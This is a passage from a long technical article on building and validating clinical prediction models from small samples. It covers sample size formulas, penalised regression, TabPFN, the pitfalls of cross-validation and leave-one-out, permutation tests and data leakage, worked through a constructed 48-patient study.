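Riley's group recommends aiming for an S of at least 0.9. Researchers must also predict R² before they have a model, usually from earlier studies. When half the patients have the outcome, the Cox-Snell R² cannot exceed 0.75, so many researchers use the Nagelkerke R², which is the Cox-Snell value divided by its maximum. A Nagelkerke R² of 0.3 then corresponds to a Cox-Snell R² of 0.225 and, if the scores follow bell curves, to an AUC of about 0.78, close to the constructed study's 0.80.

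With these values, R²/S is 0.25 and ln(0.75) is −0.288, so n = p/0.0288, or about 35 patients per parameter.

| Parameters | Patients needed for S = 0.9 | Expected S with 48 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 70 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 174 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 348 | 0.58 |
| 60 | about 2,090 | no finite fit |

The 48 constructed patients can support one parameter. With ten parameters, the fitted weights would be about 1.7 times too large. With 60, ordinary logistic regression has no finite solution, because some rule always separates the patients perfectly, and making the weights larger then always improves the fit.

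The count should include every parameter the researchers considered, even those they later dropped. A team that screens 60 features and keeps three has still used at least 60 parameters. A single feature can need several parameters, for example if the model fits a curve to it.

Models with weaker predictors need more patients. *The development and validation of a prognostic model to PREDICT Relapse*, a 2021 protocol for a depression study, had no earlier R² to use, so it assumed a cautious Nagelkerke R² of 0.15. *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, a 2021 simulation study, gives 749 patients as the required sample size for ten predictors at that value with balanced outcomes. That is about 75 patients per parameter, so 48 patients would be too few for a model with even one parameter.

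Ten events per variable is a poor guide because it ignores how strongly the features predict the outcome and how common the outcome is. The constructed study needs 35 patients per parameter, or about 17 cases per parameter, so the rule is too lenient there. *A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population‑based risk* (March 2026) plans to predict pregnancy complications with 118 parameters. The formula gives 12,196 deliveries for that model, or 7.9 events per parameter, so in this case the rule is too strict.

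*Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* (August 2026) explains that the shrinkage formula is one of three criteria in the method. The second criterion limits the optimism in R² and is less demanding here. The third requires a precise estimate of the overall risk. Estimating a risk near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 385 patients, however few parameters the model has.

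That last requirement shows that Riley's group designed the criteria for cohorts, in which the share of patients with the outcome is not known in advance. In the constructed study, the researchers fixed that share at one half. The R² also depends on the share and on the matching, so the figure of 35 patients per parameter is only a rough guide here. *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, a 2023 overview, adds that the criteria are not tailored to methods that select features or shrink weights, which a team with 60 features would normally choose.

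Even so, 48 is so far below 2,090 that refining the formula would not matter much. Many teams appear not to do this calculation at all. A 2023 review, *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, cites earlier work that found a high risk of bias from inadequate samples in 67% of studies.

### Using fewer features, chosen in advance

The simplest remedy is to give the model less freedom. The team in the constructed example could use earlier research or knowledge of the disease to choose one or two of the 60 features before looking at the outcomes. They could also average a group of related features into one score. If they do this without using the outcomes, the score adds one parameter to the model.

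Letting the data choose the features is much less reliable than choosing them in advance. The 2023 paper *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* reviews studies that repeated feature selection on resampled versions of the same dataset. In small samples, the selected features changed so much that the paper advises caution about them. It also cites arguments for fixing modelling decisions in advance.

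A model with one feature may miss most of the useful information. In a sample of 48 this is often worth accepting, since the researchers would have little chance of telling a real combination of ten features from an accidental one.

### Penalised regression

Penalised regression starts with all the features but discourages large weights. The algorithm minimises the usual measure of poor fit plus λ times a penalty. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights and makes all the weights smaller. The lasso penalises their absolute sizes and sets some to exactly zero, and the elastic net combines the two penalties. A larger λ shrinks the weights more, and researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation.

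Older simulations of shrinkage methods were encouraging. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* (2015) based its simulations on 128 cancer patients with 25 events and nine predictors. All the shrinkage methods gave better-calibrated risks than ordinary regression. According to Riley's group, a 2012 study suggested that ridge and lasso, used with care, could work with as few as 2.5 events per variable.

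Riley and colleagues examined how much results vary between datasets by simulating 500 datasets at each of ten sample sizes from 100 to 1,000. Each dataset had 20 predictors, 15 of them noise, and every model was tested on 5,000 new patients. The smallest samples had 2.5 events per predictor, as in the 2012 claim. The average model was reasonable, but with some methods the calibration slopes in those samples ranged from about 0 to 5. A team with a single dataset cannot know where its model falls in that range.

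The cause is that λ and S are also estimated from the same small dataset. Riley's group showed this with a model that predicts blood pressure from seven measurements. With 262 patients, the estimated S was 0.94 (95% interval 0.77 to 1.18). With 50 patients, it was 0.78 (0.43 to 1.21). Fifty patients were too few to show whether the spread of the predictions should be cut by more than half or slightly increased. Using one end of that interval instead of the other changed the predicted blood pressure of ten patients by more than 10 mmHg.

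They conclude that penalties are least reliable when overfitting is worst, and work best in samples large enough to need little shrinkage. Ordinary regression still performs worse on average, and it has no usable solution with 60 features and 48 patients. A penalty is sensible in the constructed study, but it does not make the study large enough for 60 features. Multiplying every weight by the same S also cannot improve a poor ranking of patients, because it leaves the order of the scores, and so the AUC, unchanged.

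### Expert knowledge

Experts can supply information that a small dataset lacks. In *Knowledge-injection for small-cohort medical image learning*, Mertens, Pfister and Höhme (2026) used a small neural network to detect liver cirrhosis in magnetic resonance scans of 19 patients. Features chosen using clinical knowledge gave consistently better results than a standard set of computed image features. The researchers also built clinical rules into the training, but the gains were small and varied greatly between test groups. The study is a proof of concept, and with 19 patients even a consistent improvement could depend on a few people.

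In *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?*, Victor (2026) trained models to recognise heat stress in 13 coral samples with 90,579 features. When expert judgement determined how many features to take from each type of measurement and how much weight to give each type, the AUC was 0.904. It was 0.902 when the program picked the same number of features at random, and 0.869 when it used them all. These differences were well within chance, so they are not evidence that any one approach was better.

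Earlier versions of Victor's paper reported that the expert settings made training more stable and that the standard model did no better than chance. Victor traced both results to an error and withdrew the claims. The program had used a single sample to choose when to test each model, so it always tested the standard model after one training step.

Mertens and colleagues used expertise to choose individual features, while Victor's settings applied it only to dividing a budget between broad types of data. Specific knowledge about a few features seems more likely to help because it removes far more of the model's freedom.

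### Models pretrained on other data

Another approach is to learn from other datasets first. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on a great many tables, often simulated ones. To use it, researchers supply their patients' features and outcomes, along with the features of a new patient. The network returns a probability in a single pass, without adjusting its weights. TabPFN is the best-known example.

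Such a model could overfit less because it has already learned in training which kinds of pattern are common in tables. The data from the 48 patients then have to identify which of those patterns applies, rather than determine every weight from scratch.

General tests on very small datasets support the idea. *TabICLv2*, a February 2026 paper on a model of the same name, compared methods on 220 non-clinical and mixed prediction tasks with 16 training samples each. A version of TabPFN came first and TabICLv2 second, ahead of all the traditional methods, but every method ran with its default settings.

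The advantage of a pretrained model over a tuned linear model can be modest. *TabOmics* (López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 46 tasks with many more features than samples, most of them based on molecular data. The mean AUC was 0.943 for the paper's own model, 0.942 for TabPFN-3.5 and 0.910 for a penalised logistic regression. Some of the tasks are unusually easy because the features include the genes that define the outcome. In *GeneICL* (October 2026), another gene-expression comparison, a pretrained model had the highest AUC, but a tuned linear model had the best balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

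Clinical studies with fewer than 100 patients give less certain results. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed 91 patients, 45 of whom developed cognitive impairment. All its models used the same ten predictors.

| Model | Cross-validated AUC | SD across the five test groups |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.822 | 0.053 |
| Random forest | 0.787 | 0.097 |
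| Logistic regression | 0.728 | 0.086 |

The gap between TabPFN and the random forest is smaller than the variation between test groups, and the researchers do not claim that TabPFN is superior. In patients from a separate research project, TabPFN's AUC was 0.742, which is clearly below its internal AUC but respectable for a model with nine training patients per predictor.

*Combining BulkFormer and TabPFN to predict post-transplant function from kidney biopsies* (Tingle, Kourounis and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 34 donated kidneys, nine of which were slow to work after transplantation. TabPFN did no better than chance when given the activity of thousands of genes directly. The researchers then used BulkFormer, a model pretrained on more than 500,000 gene-expression samples, to condense each biopsy into 643 numbers. With these as input, TabPFN reached an AUC of 0.82 (95% interval 0.67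 to 0.97).

That figure comes from the best-performing of several ways of condensing the data, and two of the others did not clearly beat chance. When the team ran the same method separately on 263 kidneys, the AUC was 0.59. They attribute the difference to the biopsies, which were taken from kidneys that a machine was supplying with warm fluid in the smaller group and from cold kidneys in the larger one. This is plausible, and the same way of condensing the data performed best in both groups. But a small sample and a choice among several variants could also have produced much of the difference.

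TabPFN shows little advantage over established methods on larger clinical datasets. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, compared it with twelve established methods on cohorts of 788 to 139,528 patients. TabPFN beat the best established method in two of twelve tasks, and most differences in AUC were within 0.02. Of the 21 earlier clinical comparisons they count, seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured established methods, and in the other seven the better method depended on the task.

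Pretraining does not guarantee accurate risks either. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared three pretrained models with a penalised logistic regression on simulated patients whose true risks were known. The pretrained models' calibration slopes were about as good as the regression's in 36 or 37 of the 48 main scenarios, depending on the model. The pretrained models were clearly better only with 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events. In the other scenarios with 200 patients, the estimates often favoured the pretrained models but were too uncertain to count as a difference. The smallest simulated sample was 200 patients, more than four times the size of the constructed study.

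## Cross-validation: what it estimates and how far it can be trusted

With 60 features, an algorithm can fit any 48 patients perfectly, so only testing on patients outside the training data can show whether a model works. Setting patients aside for testing leaves fewer for training, which is a serious loss in a small study. Cross-validation reduces this loss by using each patient for both training and testing, in different models. The resulting estimate is harder to interpret than a score from a separate test set, and its uncertainty is harder to calculate.

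### Dividing the 48 patients

The simplest test is a single held-out split. The team in the constructed study sets aside 12 patients at random, six cases and six controls, trains a model on the other 36, and tests it once on the 12. There are about 18 billion ways to choose those 12. If every model misclassified the same ten of the 48 patients, the test group would contain 2.5 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The choice of split alone would then give the measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

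In k-fold cross-validation, the team divides the patients into k equal groups called folds. With six folds, each has four cases and four controls. In a matched study, both members of a pair should stay in the same fold. The team trains a model on five folds (40 patients), tests it on the remaining eight patients, and repeats this until every fold has been the test group once. If the six models classify 7, 5, 8, 6, 6 and 6 of their eight test patients correctly, the total is 38 out of 48, the constructed study's result. The team then usually trains a seventh model on all 48 patients and reports that model.

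Repeated k-fold cross-validation repeats the whole procedure with new random folds, perhaps 50 times, and averages the results. This removes most of the effect of chance in how the patients were divided, but, as Baygin and colleagues point out, it adds no new patients. Leave-one-out cross-validation makes every patient a separate fold, so repeating the division would produce the same folds. With 48 patients, the team trains 48 models, each on 47 patients, and tests each model on the one left out.

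| Method | Models trained for testing | Patients in each training set | Times each patient is tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single held-out split | 1 | 36 | 12 patients once, 36 never |
| Six-fold | 6 | 40 | 1 |
| Six-fold, repeated 50 times | 300 | 40 | 50 |
| Leave-one-out | 48 | 47 | 1 |

The single split's one clear advantage is that its 12 test patients are independent of the model, so an ordinary confidence interval is valid. But that interval is very wide. If the model classified nine of the 12 correctly, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 47% to 91%.

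### The score describes the recipe

The cross-validated 79% comes from the test scores of six models, none of which is the model the team reports. The team built all seven with the same recipe, meaning everything it does to turn patients' data into a model, including any choice of features or settings.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguished two quantities that a cross-validation score might estimate. One is the error rate of the particular model trained on the data at hand. The other is the average error rate of models trained by the same procedure on other samples of the same size. A doctor who wants to use the model needs the first, and a researcher comparing algorithms may prefer the second. Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average more precisely than the error of the particular model.

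The proof uses a classical fact about linear regression with normally distributed noise: for a given set of feature values, the fitted weights are statistically independent of the residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted outcomes. The model's true error depends on the data only through the weights, while the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals. A sample that happens to produce unusually good weights is therefore no more likely to produce a good cross-validated score. A cross-validated score from a second dataset with the same feature values and new outcomes would be just as informative about the model as the score from its own data.

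Suppose two teams apply the constructed study's recipe to different groups of 48 patients, and by luck one gets a model with a true accuracy of 80% and the other a model with 70%. If the theorem applied exactly, their cross-validated scores would not help tell which team had the better model. However, the proof does not cover classification or penalised regression. In simulations of logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the cross-validated error and the model's true error, and again only a weak relation when they added penalties. This agrees with the breast-tumour simulations described earlier, where the two were almost unrelated in samples of 50.

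Six-fold cross-validation on 48 patients estimates the average performance of models trained on 40. The reported model was trained on all 48 and will usually be slightly better, so cross-validation tends to underestimate its performance a little. In one simulation by Bates and colleagues, with 50 observations and 500 features, the cross-validated squared error was about 10% higher than the true average. Leave-one-out cross-validation reduces this bias because each training set lacks only one patient.

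### Why the usual interval is too narrow

The intervals given earlier for the constructed study treat the 48 test results as independent, but under cross-validation the results are dependent. Any two of the six training sets share 32 of their 40 patients, so the models tend to make similar mistakes. Each patient also helps to train the five models that classify the patients in other folds, so one unusual patient can affect many test results.

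Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out what this does to the uncertainty. Let each patient's error be 1 if the model misclassifies the patient and 0 otherwise. For n patients in folds of m, the variance of the average error is

variance = [σ² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ] / n

where σ² is the variance of a single error, ω is the covariance between errors in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between errors in different folds. For the constructed study this becomes (σ² + 7ω + 40γ)/48. The usual formula keeps only σ²/48.

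Because γ is multiplied by 40, even a tiny value matters. If errors had a correlation of 0.02, both within and between folds, the true variance would be 1.94 times the usual estimate, and the interval would need to be about 39% wider. A sample of 48 patients is too small to detect a correlation of 0.02.

Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimator of the variance of the cross-validation estimate is unbiased for every possible distribution of the data. They first showed that such an estimator would have to be a weighted sum of products of the patients' errors. To reproduce the formula above, the weights would have to add up to 1/48 + 7/48 + 40/48, which is 1. But the expected value of each product also includes the square of the average error rate, and removing that square requires weights that add up to 0, so no set of weights can meet both conditions.

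A run of cross-validation produces a single average, which is not enough to estimate how much that average would vary in other samples. Repeating the procedure with new folds does not help, because every repetition uses the same 48 patients. Leave-one-out has the same problem. Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem does not rule out a variance estimator that is only slightly biased, but they found no guarantee that the bias would be small.

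The usual confidence intervals can be much too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated studies with 90 observations and 1,000 features, four of which carried information. The usual 90% intervals should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time, but they missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. If the same factor applied to the constructed study, its 95% interval for accuracy would grow from 66%–88% to roughly 60%–95%. The right factor for any real study depends on its data and algorithm.

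Bates and colleagues also proposed a remedy that relies on repeated cross-validation. They leave out one fold, cross-validate on the remaining patients, and compare the estimate with the error that a model trained on those patients makes in the fold they left out. The squared difference includes both the error of cross-validation and the chance error of a small test group, which they estimate and subtract. Averaging over many random divisions gives a width for the interval. They call this nested cross-validation, a name more often used for a method of choosing a model's settings without using the test patients. In the simulations with 90 observations, the new intervals missed the true error of the fitted model about 13% of the time. With 50 observations and 500 features, they still did better than the usual intervals, but neither kind was reliable.

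A common shortcut is to report the spread of scores across folds. In the constructed example, fold accuracies range from 63% to 100% with a standard deviation of 13 points, so a paper might report 79% ± 13%. The ± 13% describes how accuracy varies between groups of eight patients and is not a confidence interval. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of folds gives a standard error, but it is too small for the reasons above. Repeating the cross-validation shrinks it further, because the number of scores grows while the number of patients stays the same.

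### When leave-one-out gets every patient wrong

Leave-one-out cross-validation appeals in a small study because it keeps the most patients for training, but it can produce an absurd result when the groups are the same size.

A rule that ignores all 60 features and predicts whichever group is larger in the training set would be right half the time on new patients, if half of them are cases. In leave-one-out on the constructed study, its accuracy is 0 out of 48. Each time the team leaves someone out, that person's group has 23 members left and the other has 24, so the rule predicts the wrong group. The opposite rule, which predicts the smaller group, gets all 48 right, but it too would be right only half the time on new patients.

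This collapse in accuracy happens only when the groups are exactly equal in size, as they are after one-to-one matching. With 25 cases and 23 controls, cases would be the majority in every training set, and the rule would classify 25 of the 48 participants correctly.

Leave-one-out cross-validation can distort the AUC whatever the balance of cases and controls. If a model gave each patient a score equal to the share of cases in its training set, every case in the constructed study would score 23/47 (0.489) and every control 24/47 (0.511). The control would score higher than the case in all 576 case-control pairs, giving an AUC of 0. Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025) proved in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that this reverse relation between the left-out patient's group and the training average arises in every leave-one-out analysis, regardless of the data or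 the model.

This bias affects real algorithms because their predictions move towards the training average when the features have little predictive value. On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, Austin and colleagues found an average leave-one-out AUC of 0.23 for penalised logistic regression and 0.48 for random forests. The bias worsened as the penalty increased, and under strong penalties the AUC was 0. A team that uses leave-one-out AUC to choose its penalty will therefore tend to choose one that is too weak, but a study with 60 features and 48 patients needs a stronger one.

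The effect on published clinical models seems to be much smaller. Austin and colleagues reanalysed four, including one that predicts side effects of immunotherapy for melanoma, and found that correcting the bias raised the AUC by 0.005 to 0.021. Models with a strong signal depend less on the training average, so the bias matters most when the signal is weak. It could then make a modest but real association look like none. The bias may also have contributed to the poor leave-one-out result in the study of musician's dystonia, although chance alone could explain that result.

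Measures that use each patient's predicted risk separately are less affected. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a case, 0 for a control). In the constructed study, the model that predicts the training average would have a leave-one-out Brier score of 0.261, close to the correct 0.25.

### Leave-pair-out and other corrections

The bias disappears if every training set has the same share of cases. Six-fold cross-validation achieves this in the constructed study, because each fold removes four cases and four controls, leaving 20 of each. Ten-fold cross-validation would not, because groups of 24 cannot be divided equally into ten. Austin and colleagues propose a version of leave-one-out that restores the balance by also dropping one randomly chosen patient from the opposite group, so each model trains on 23 cases and 23 controls.

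A more direct method for the AUC is to leave out each possible pair of one case and one control in turn and count how often the case scores higher. The 2015 epilepsy study in the first section used it. Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014) developed the method for small medical datasets in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, then found that machine-learning researchers had already described it as leave-pair-out cross-validation.

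In the constructed study, leave-pair-out requires 576 models, each trained on 46 patients, but both scores in each pair come from the same model. In ordinary six-fold cross-validation, each fold contains 16 pairs of a case and a control, so averaging the AUCs of the six folds uses only 96 of the 576 pairs. Pooling all 48 scores uses every pair, but in 480 of them the two scores come from different models and may not be on the same scale. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues, 2018) reports that averaging gives highly variable results in small datasets and that pooling can give badly biased ones.

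Leave-pair-out produces an AUC but no ranking of the patients, so researchers cannot use it to choose a threshold or to report sensitivity and specificity. Montoya Perez and colleagues solved this with a tournament, which leaves out every possible pair of patients in turn, including pairs of two cases or two controls, and scores each patient by the number of comparisons in which that patient received the higher prediction. With 48 patients, this would require training 1,128 models. In tests with samples of 30, the tournament gave nearly the same AUC as leave-pair-out with ridge regression. The leave-one-out AUC was clearly too low with ten features, but this bias disappeared with 1,000 features.

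In *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias...*, Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023) compared several resampling methods in simulated studies of 50 and 100 people with five predictors. Leave-one-out was the worst method for estimating the AUC, and with ridge regression its estimate was too low by as much as 0.27. They recommend leave-pair-out, repeated five-fold cross-validation or one of two bootstrap methods.

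The first of these, the enhanced bootstrap, estimates optimism and subtracts it. The researchers draw a sample of the same size from their patients, with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. They train a model on this sample, measure how much better it does there than on the original patients, and average the difference over 200 samples.

The method did well in the simulations, but it would fail in the constructed study if the team used all 60 features without a penalty. A bootstrap sample of 48 contains about 64% of the original patients, and the model would fit these perfectly. Even with meaningless labels, it would classify about 82% of the original patients correctly: the 64% it had trained on and half of the rest. The estimated optimism would be 18 points instead of 50, and the corrected accuracy would be 82% instead of 50%. The second method, the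 .632+ bootstrap, reduces this problem by giving weight to the model's performance on the patients left out of the bootstrap sample.

### What a permutation test shows

Because the usual formulas understate the uncertainty, a team that wants to know whether its result could be chance needs another kind of test. In a permutation test, the team shuffles the labels "case" and "control" among the 48 patients, which breaks any link between the features and the condition. It then repeats the entire analysis, including feature selection and cross-validation, and records the accuracy. After doing this 999 times, it knows what accuracies its method produces when there is nothing to find. (With matched controls, the team should swap labels within pairs.)

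The p-value is the number of shuffled results at least as good as the real one, plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one. If four of the 999 shuffled analyses classified 38 or more patients correctly, the p-value would be 5/1,000, or 0.005.

The shuffled analyses use the same overlapping training sets as the real one, so the permutation test accounts for the dependence between folds without having to estimate it. The test also accounts for the leave-one-out bias, which lowers the shuffled scores too, and it exposes overfitting that a comparison with coin tossing would miss. If the team applied the test to its training accuracy of 100%, every shuffled analysis would also reach 100%, and the p-value would be 1. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) reports a literature search that suggested only about 15% of studies decoding brain scans used permutation tests.

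A permutation test is reliable only if every step that used the labels is repeated after each shuffle. If the team picked its ten best features with the real labels and shuffled only afterwards, the choice of features would favour the real labels over the shuffled ones, and pure noise could produce a small p-value.

A significant result shows that the features contain some information about which patients are cases and that the recipe can find it. It does not show that the accuracy is 79%, or high enough to be useful, since a recipe with a true accuracy of 65% can also give a small p-value. It also does not show that the information concerns the disease. If the cases were recorded with one device and the controls with another, a model that distinguished the devices would also produce a significant result.

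### Wide error bars and the case for repeated splitting

Varoquaux warned that brain-imaging researchers were placing too much trust in cross-validation on small samples. In simulations where a linear classifier had a true accuracy of about 75%, Varoquaux compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new observations. In 90% of the simulated studies, the two differed by no more than about 15 percentage points for samples of 30 and 10 points for samples of 100. For 48 patients, this implies a 90% range of roughly 12 to 14 points in either direction.

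Varoquaux then replaced the trained classifier with the best possible rule, fixed in advance, and the estimation errors were about as large. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from testing on too few people rather than from unstable training. The standard errors that researchers calculate across folds left out much of this uncertainty.

| Simulated studies of 30 | Error range calculated from the folds | Error range observed |
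|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | ±13.8 points | ±18.9 points |
| 50 random splits, 20% held out | ±3.4 points | ±15.3 points |

When error bars are wide, teams that try many analyses are also more likely to find a high accuracy by chance. Varoquaux took one volunteer's brain scans and altered the labels so that the true accuracy was 50%, then ran almost 50 standard analyses. The accuracies ranged from 44% to 52% with data from all 12 scanning sessions, but the best reached 71% with data from four.

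Recent work is more favourable to cross-validation. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) measured the "sample gain", which is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give results as stable as those from repeated random splits. On simulated data, the gain reached about 5 for ridge regression and 15 for a less stable algorithm after 200 splits. On medical images and text, it reached up to about 11 after 20 splits. Researchers often stop at five splits when each holds out a fifth of the data, but the gain was still rising after five splits in every setting.

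Their approximate formula for the gain after K splits explains these numbers:

gain ≈ K / (1 + (K − 1)ω)

In this formula, ω is the fraction of patients held out, multiplied by the correlation between two models' errors on patients they both test. It is different from the covariance ω in the earlier formula. Suppose the constructed team repeatedly holds out eight of its 48 patients. If all the models misclassify the same patients, the correlation is 1, ω is 1/6, and the gain cannot exceed 6. At that limit, the estimate is as precise as one from testing a single model on 48 patients, the number in the whole study. If the correlation is 0.5, the limit is 12, because averaging over many models also removes some of the noise from individual models' errors.

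The formula ignores that patients used for testing in one split are used for training in another, and this overlap lowers the gain when data are scarce. Eve and colleagues found smaller gains with the fewest training examples, although in simulations with 5 to 100 examples the gain was still growing after 20 splits. The gain also does not account for differences in true accuracy between the models, so it does not make the score a better guide to the one model the team reports.

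Cross-validation has the same advantage over a single split on small sets of medical images. Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, trained neural networks to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays and dangerous skin lesions in photographs. Each run tried 50 combinations of settings and chose the best by five-fold cross-validation or by performance on a held-out fifth of the images. Buturović then compared the validation AUC of the chosen settings with the final model's AUC on at least 2,000 other images. With 100 images for development, the gap between the two AUCs was 0.11 to 0.15 smaller with cross-validation than with the single split. With 3,000 images, it was at most 0.025 smaller.

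A held-out fifth of 100 images is only 20, of which about four or five show the disease, so the best of 50 scores on them is bound to be partly luck. Cross-validation gave Buturović a more realistic estimate of performance and took five times as much computation, but the final models were about as good as those whose settings were chosen on a single held-out fifth.

These findings do not contradict Varoquaux's warning, because Varoquaux measured how far the cross-validated score lies from the true value, while the 2026 studies compared cross-validation with a single held-out split of the same data. For an accuracy of 79%, the standard error is about 12 points with 12 test patients and 6 points with 48. Cross-validation can reduce the error from 12 points towards 6, but an error of 6 points or more is still large. This is consistent with Varoquaux's simulations, in which 50 random splits reduced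 the observed error by about a fifth compared with leave-one-out.

Eve and colleagues also show that the variance of the average over K splits has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The other comes from the finite set of patients, so it remains however many splits the team makes, and only recruiting more patients will reduce it. For the constructed study, repeated six-fold cross-validation is a better use of the data than holding out 12 patients, provided the team does not mistake the stability of the repeated score for precision.

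### Errors shared by all 48 patients

Cross-validation compares the 48 patients only with one another, so it cannot detect an error that affects all of them in the same way. Suppose the hypothetical team recorded every case in intensive care and every control in an outpatient clinic with less electrical interference. A model that detected the interference would do well in every fold, because the held-out cases would have it too. More repetitions would make the score steadier and a permutation test would be significant, but neither would reveal the problem.

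Mistaken diagnoses have a similar effect. If the doctors consistently labelled a milder disease as the condition, the model would learn to recognise that disease, and its predictions would be scored as correct because the test labels contain the same mistake. The 100 discarded episodes are absent from every fold, so the 79% applies only to recordings that passed the quality check. Cases also make up half of every fold, so cross-validation will reproduce the positive predictive value of 77% even if only one patient in a hundred on a real ward has the condition.

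## Leakage: when the test patients influence the model

Leakage occurs when information about the test patients affects the model or the choice of model, and it can keep cross-validation from revealing overfitting. Baygin and colleagues define it by what the researchers could know when making a real prediction. A doctor who applies the constructed study's model to a new patient cannot use that patient's diagnosis to pick the features, so the team must not use its test patients' diagnoses to pick them either.

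Leakage usually happens because researchers use data from all 48 patients in a step before training, often one that seems like preparation. Few train a model on their test patients outright.

### Choosing features before dividing the patients

Suppose the hypothetical team compares the 24 cases with the 24 controls on all 60 features, keeps the features that differ most, and only then runs six-fold cross-validation. The eight patients in each test fold have already helped to choose the features. A feature that happens to separate cases from controls among those eight is therefore more likely to have been kept.

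The size of the effect is easy to calculate if none of the 60 features has anything to do with the condition. Each then has a true AUC of 0.5, and its observed AUC varies by chance with a standard error of

SE = √[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂)] = √[49 / (12 × 576)] = 0.084

An AUC of 0.3 is as useful as one of 0.7, because the model can reverse the feature, so the team looks for the AUC furthest from 0.5 in either direction. A single noise feature has a 98.85% chance of landing within 2.53 standard errors of 0.5. The chance that 60 independent noise features all do so is 0.9885⁶⁰, or about half. The standard error here is 0.084, so in about half of such studies the best feature, reversed if necessary, has an AUC of at least 0.5 + 2.53 × 0.084 = 0.71.

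Combining several of these features inflates the apparent performance further. If the team adds up the ten noise features with the largest differences between the groups, reversing the sign of those that are lower in cases, the total will have an AUC of about 0.88 in the same 48 patients. A threshold midway between the group averages will classify about 80% of them correctly, or 38 out of 48, which is the constructed study's result. Cross-validation after this step would give a similar figure, because the features were chosen using the patients in every fold, but the model would be right only half the time on new patients.

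To stop this leak, the team must choose the features again in each fold, using only its 40 training patients.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, demonstrated the problem when several teams were reporting that two or three genes could classify tumours almost perfectly. They took 62 colon samples with measurements of 2,000 genes and shuffled the labels "tumour" and "normal" to remove any real link between the genes and the labels. When they chose genes using all the samples, the leave-one-out error was close to zero with 128 genes. When they repeated the choice inside each fold, the error was 40% to 45%. Chance is slightly below 50% here because 40 of the 62 samples were tumours. With the true labels, the estimated error of a three-gene rule was 6.5% by the first method, and that of similar rules was about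 15% by the second. The genes were informative, but much less so than the published results suggested.

The same mistake has a similar effect on recent data. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, analysed blood samples from 40 people with Parkinson's disease and 19 without it, each with 22,277 measurements of gene activity. They kept the 50 measurements that differed most between the groups. The AUC was 0.998 when they chose the 50 using all 59 people and 0.711 when they chose them using only the training folds. The model, settings and folds were the same in both cases.

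### Tuning and choosing among models

Most algorithms have settings that the researchers must choose, such as the strength of a penalty. A common method is to run cross-validation with each setting, keep the one with the best score, and report that score. The test patients then influence the model through the scores used to choose the setting. Each score depends partly on luck, and the highest is probably due in part to good luck with these particular patients.

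Suppose the hypothetical team tries 20 settings, all with a true accuracy of 65%. With 48 patients, each score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the 20 scores were independent, the highest would average about 78%. Testing every setting on the same patients makes the scores correlated, and with a correlation of 0.8 the highest would average about 71%.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this bias on simulated studies of 40 samples with 6,000 noise features. One of their methods, shrunken centroids, moves each group's average profile towards the overall average by an adjustable amount, then assigns a sample to the group with the closer average. When they chose the amount that minimised the cross-validated error, that error averaged 37.8%, although the true error was 50%. The cross-validated error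 was below 30% in almost a fifth of the simulated studies. For a support vector machine, it averaged 41.7%.

Choosing a model's settings by their scores can also make the model worse. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) showed that researchers can overfit when choosing a model as well as when training one. If the scores are noisy, the best-scoring setting may fit the accidents of the sample and perform worse on new patients. The risk grows with the number of settings tried and shrinks with the number of patients.

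Choosing the threshold using the test patients also causes leakage. If the constructed model's scores were pure noise, the best threshold for the 48 patients would classify about 28 of them correctly on average, instead of 24. The team should set the threshold using only the training patients in each fold.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation solves the problem by treating the search for settings as part of the training. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Mervyn Stone described the procedure before it had this name, and Varma and Simon later showed how large the bias could be without it.

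In the constructed study, with 20 combinations of penalty and number of features to compare, the procedure is as follows.

1. Divide the 48 patients into six outer folds of four cases and four controls, keeping matched pairs together.
2. Set one outer fold aside and divide the remaining 40 patients into five inner folds of eight.
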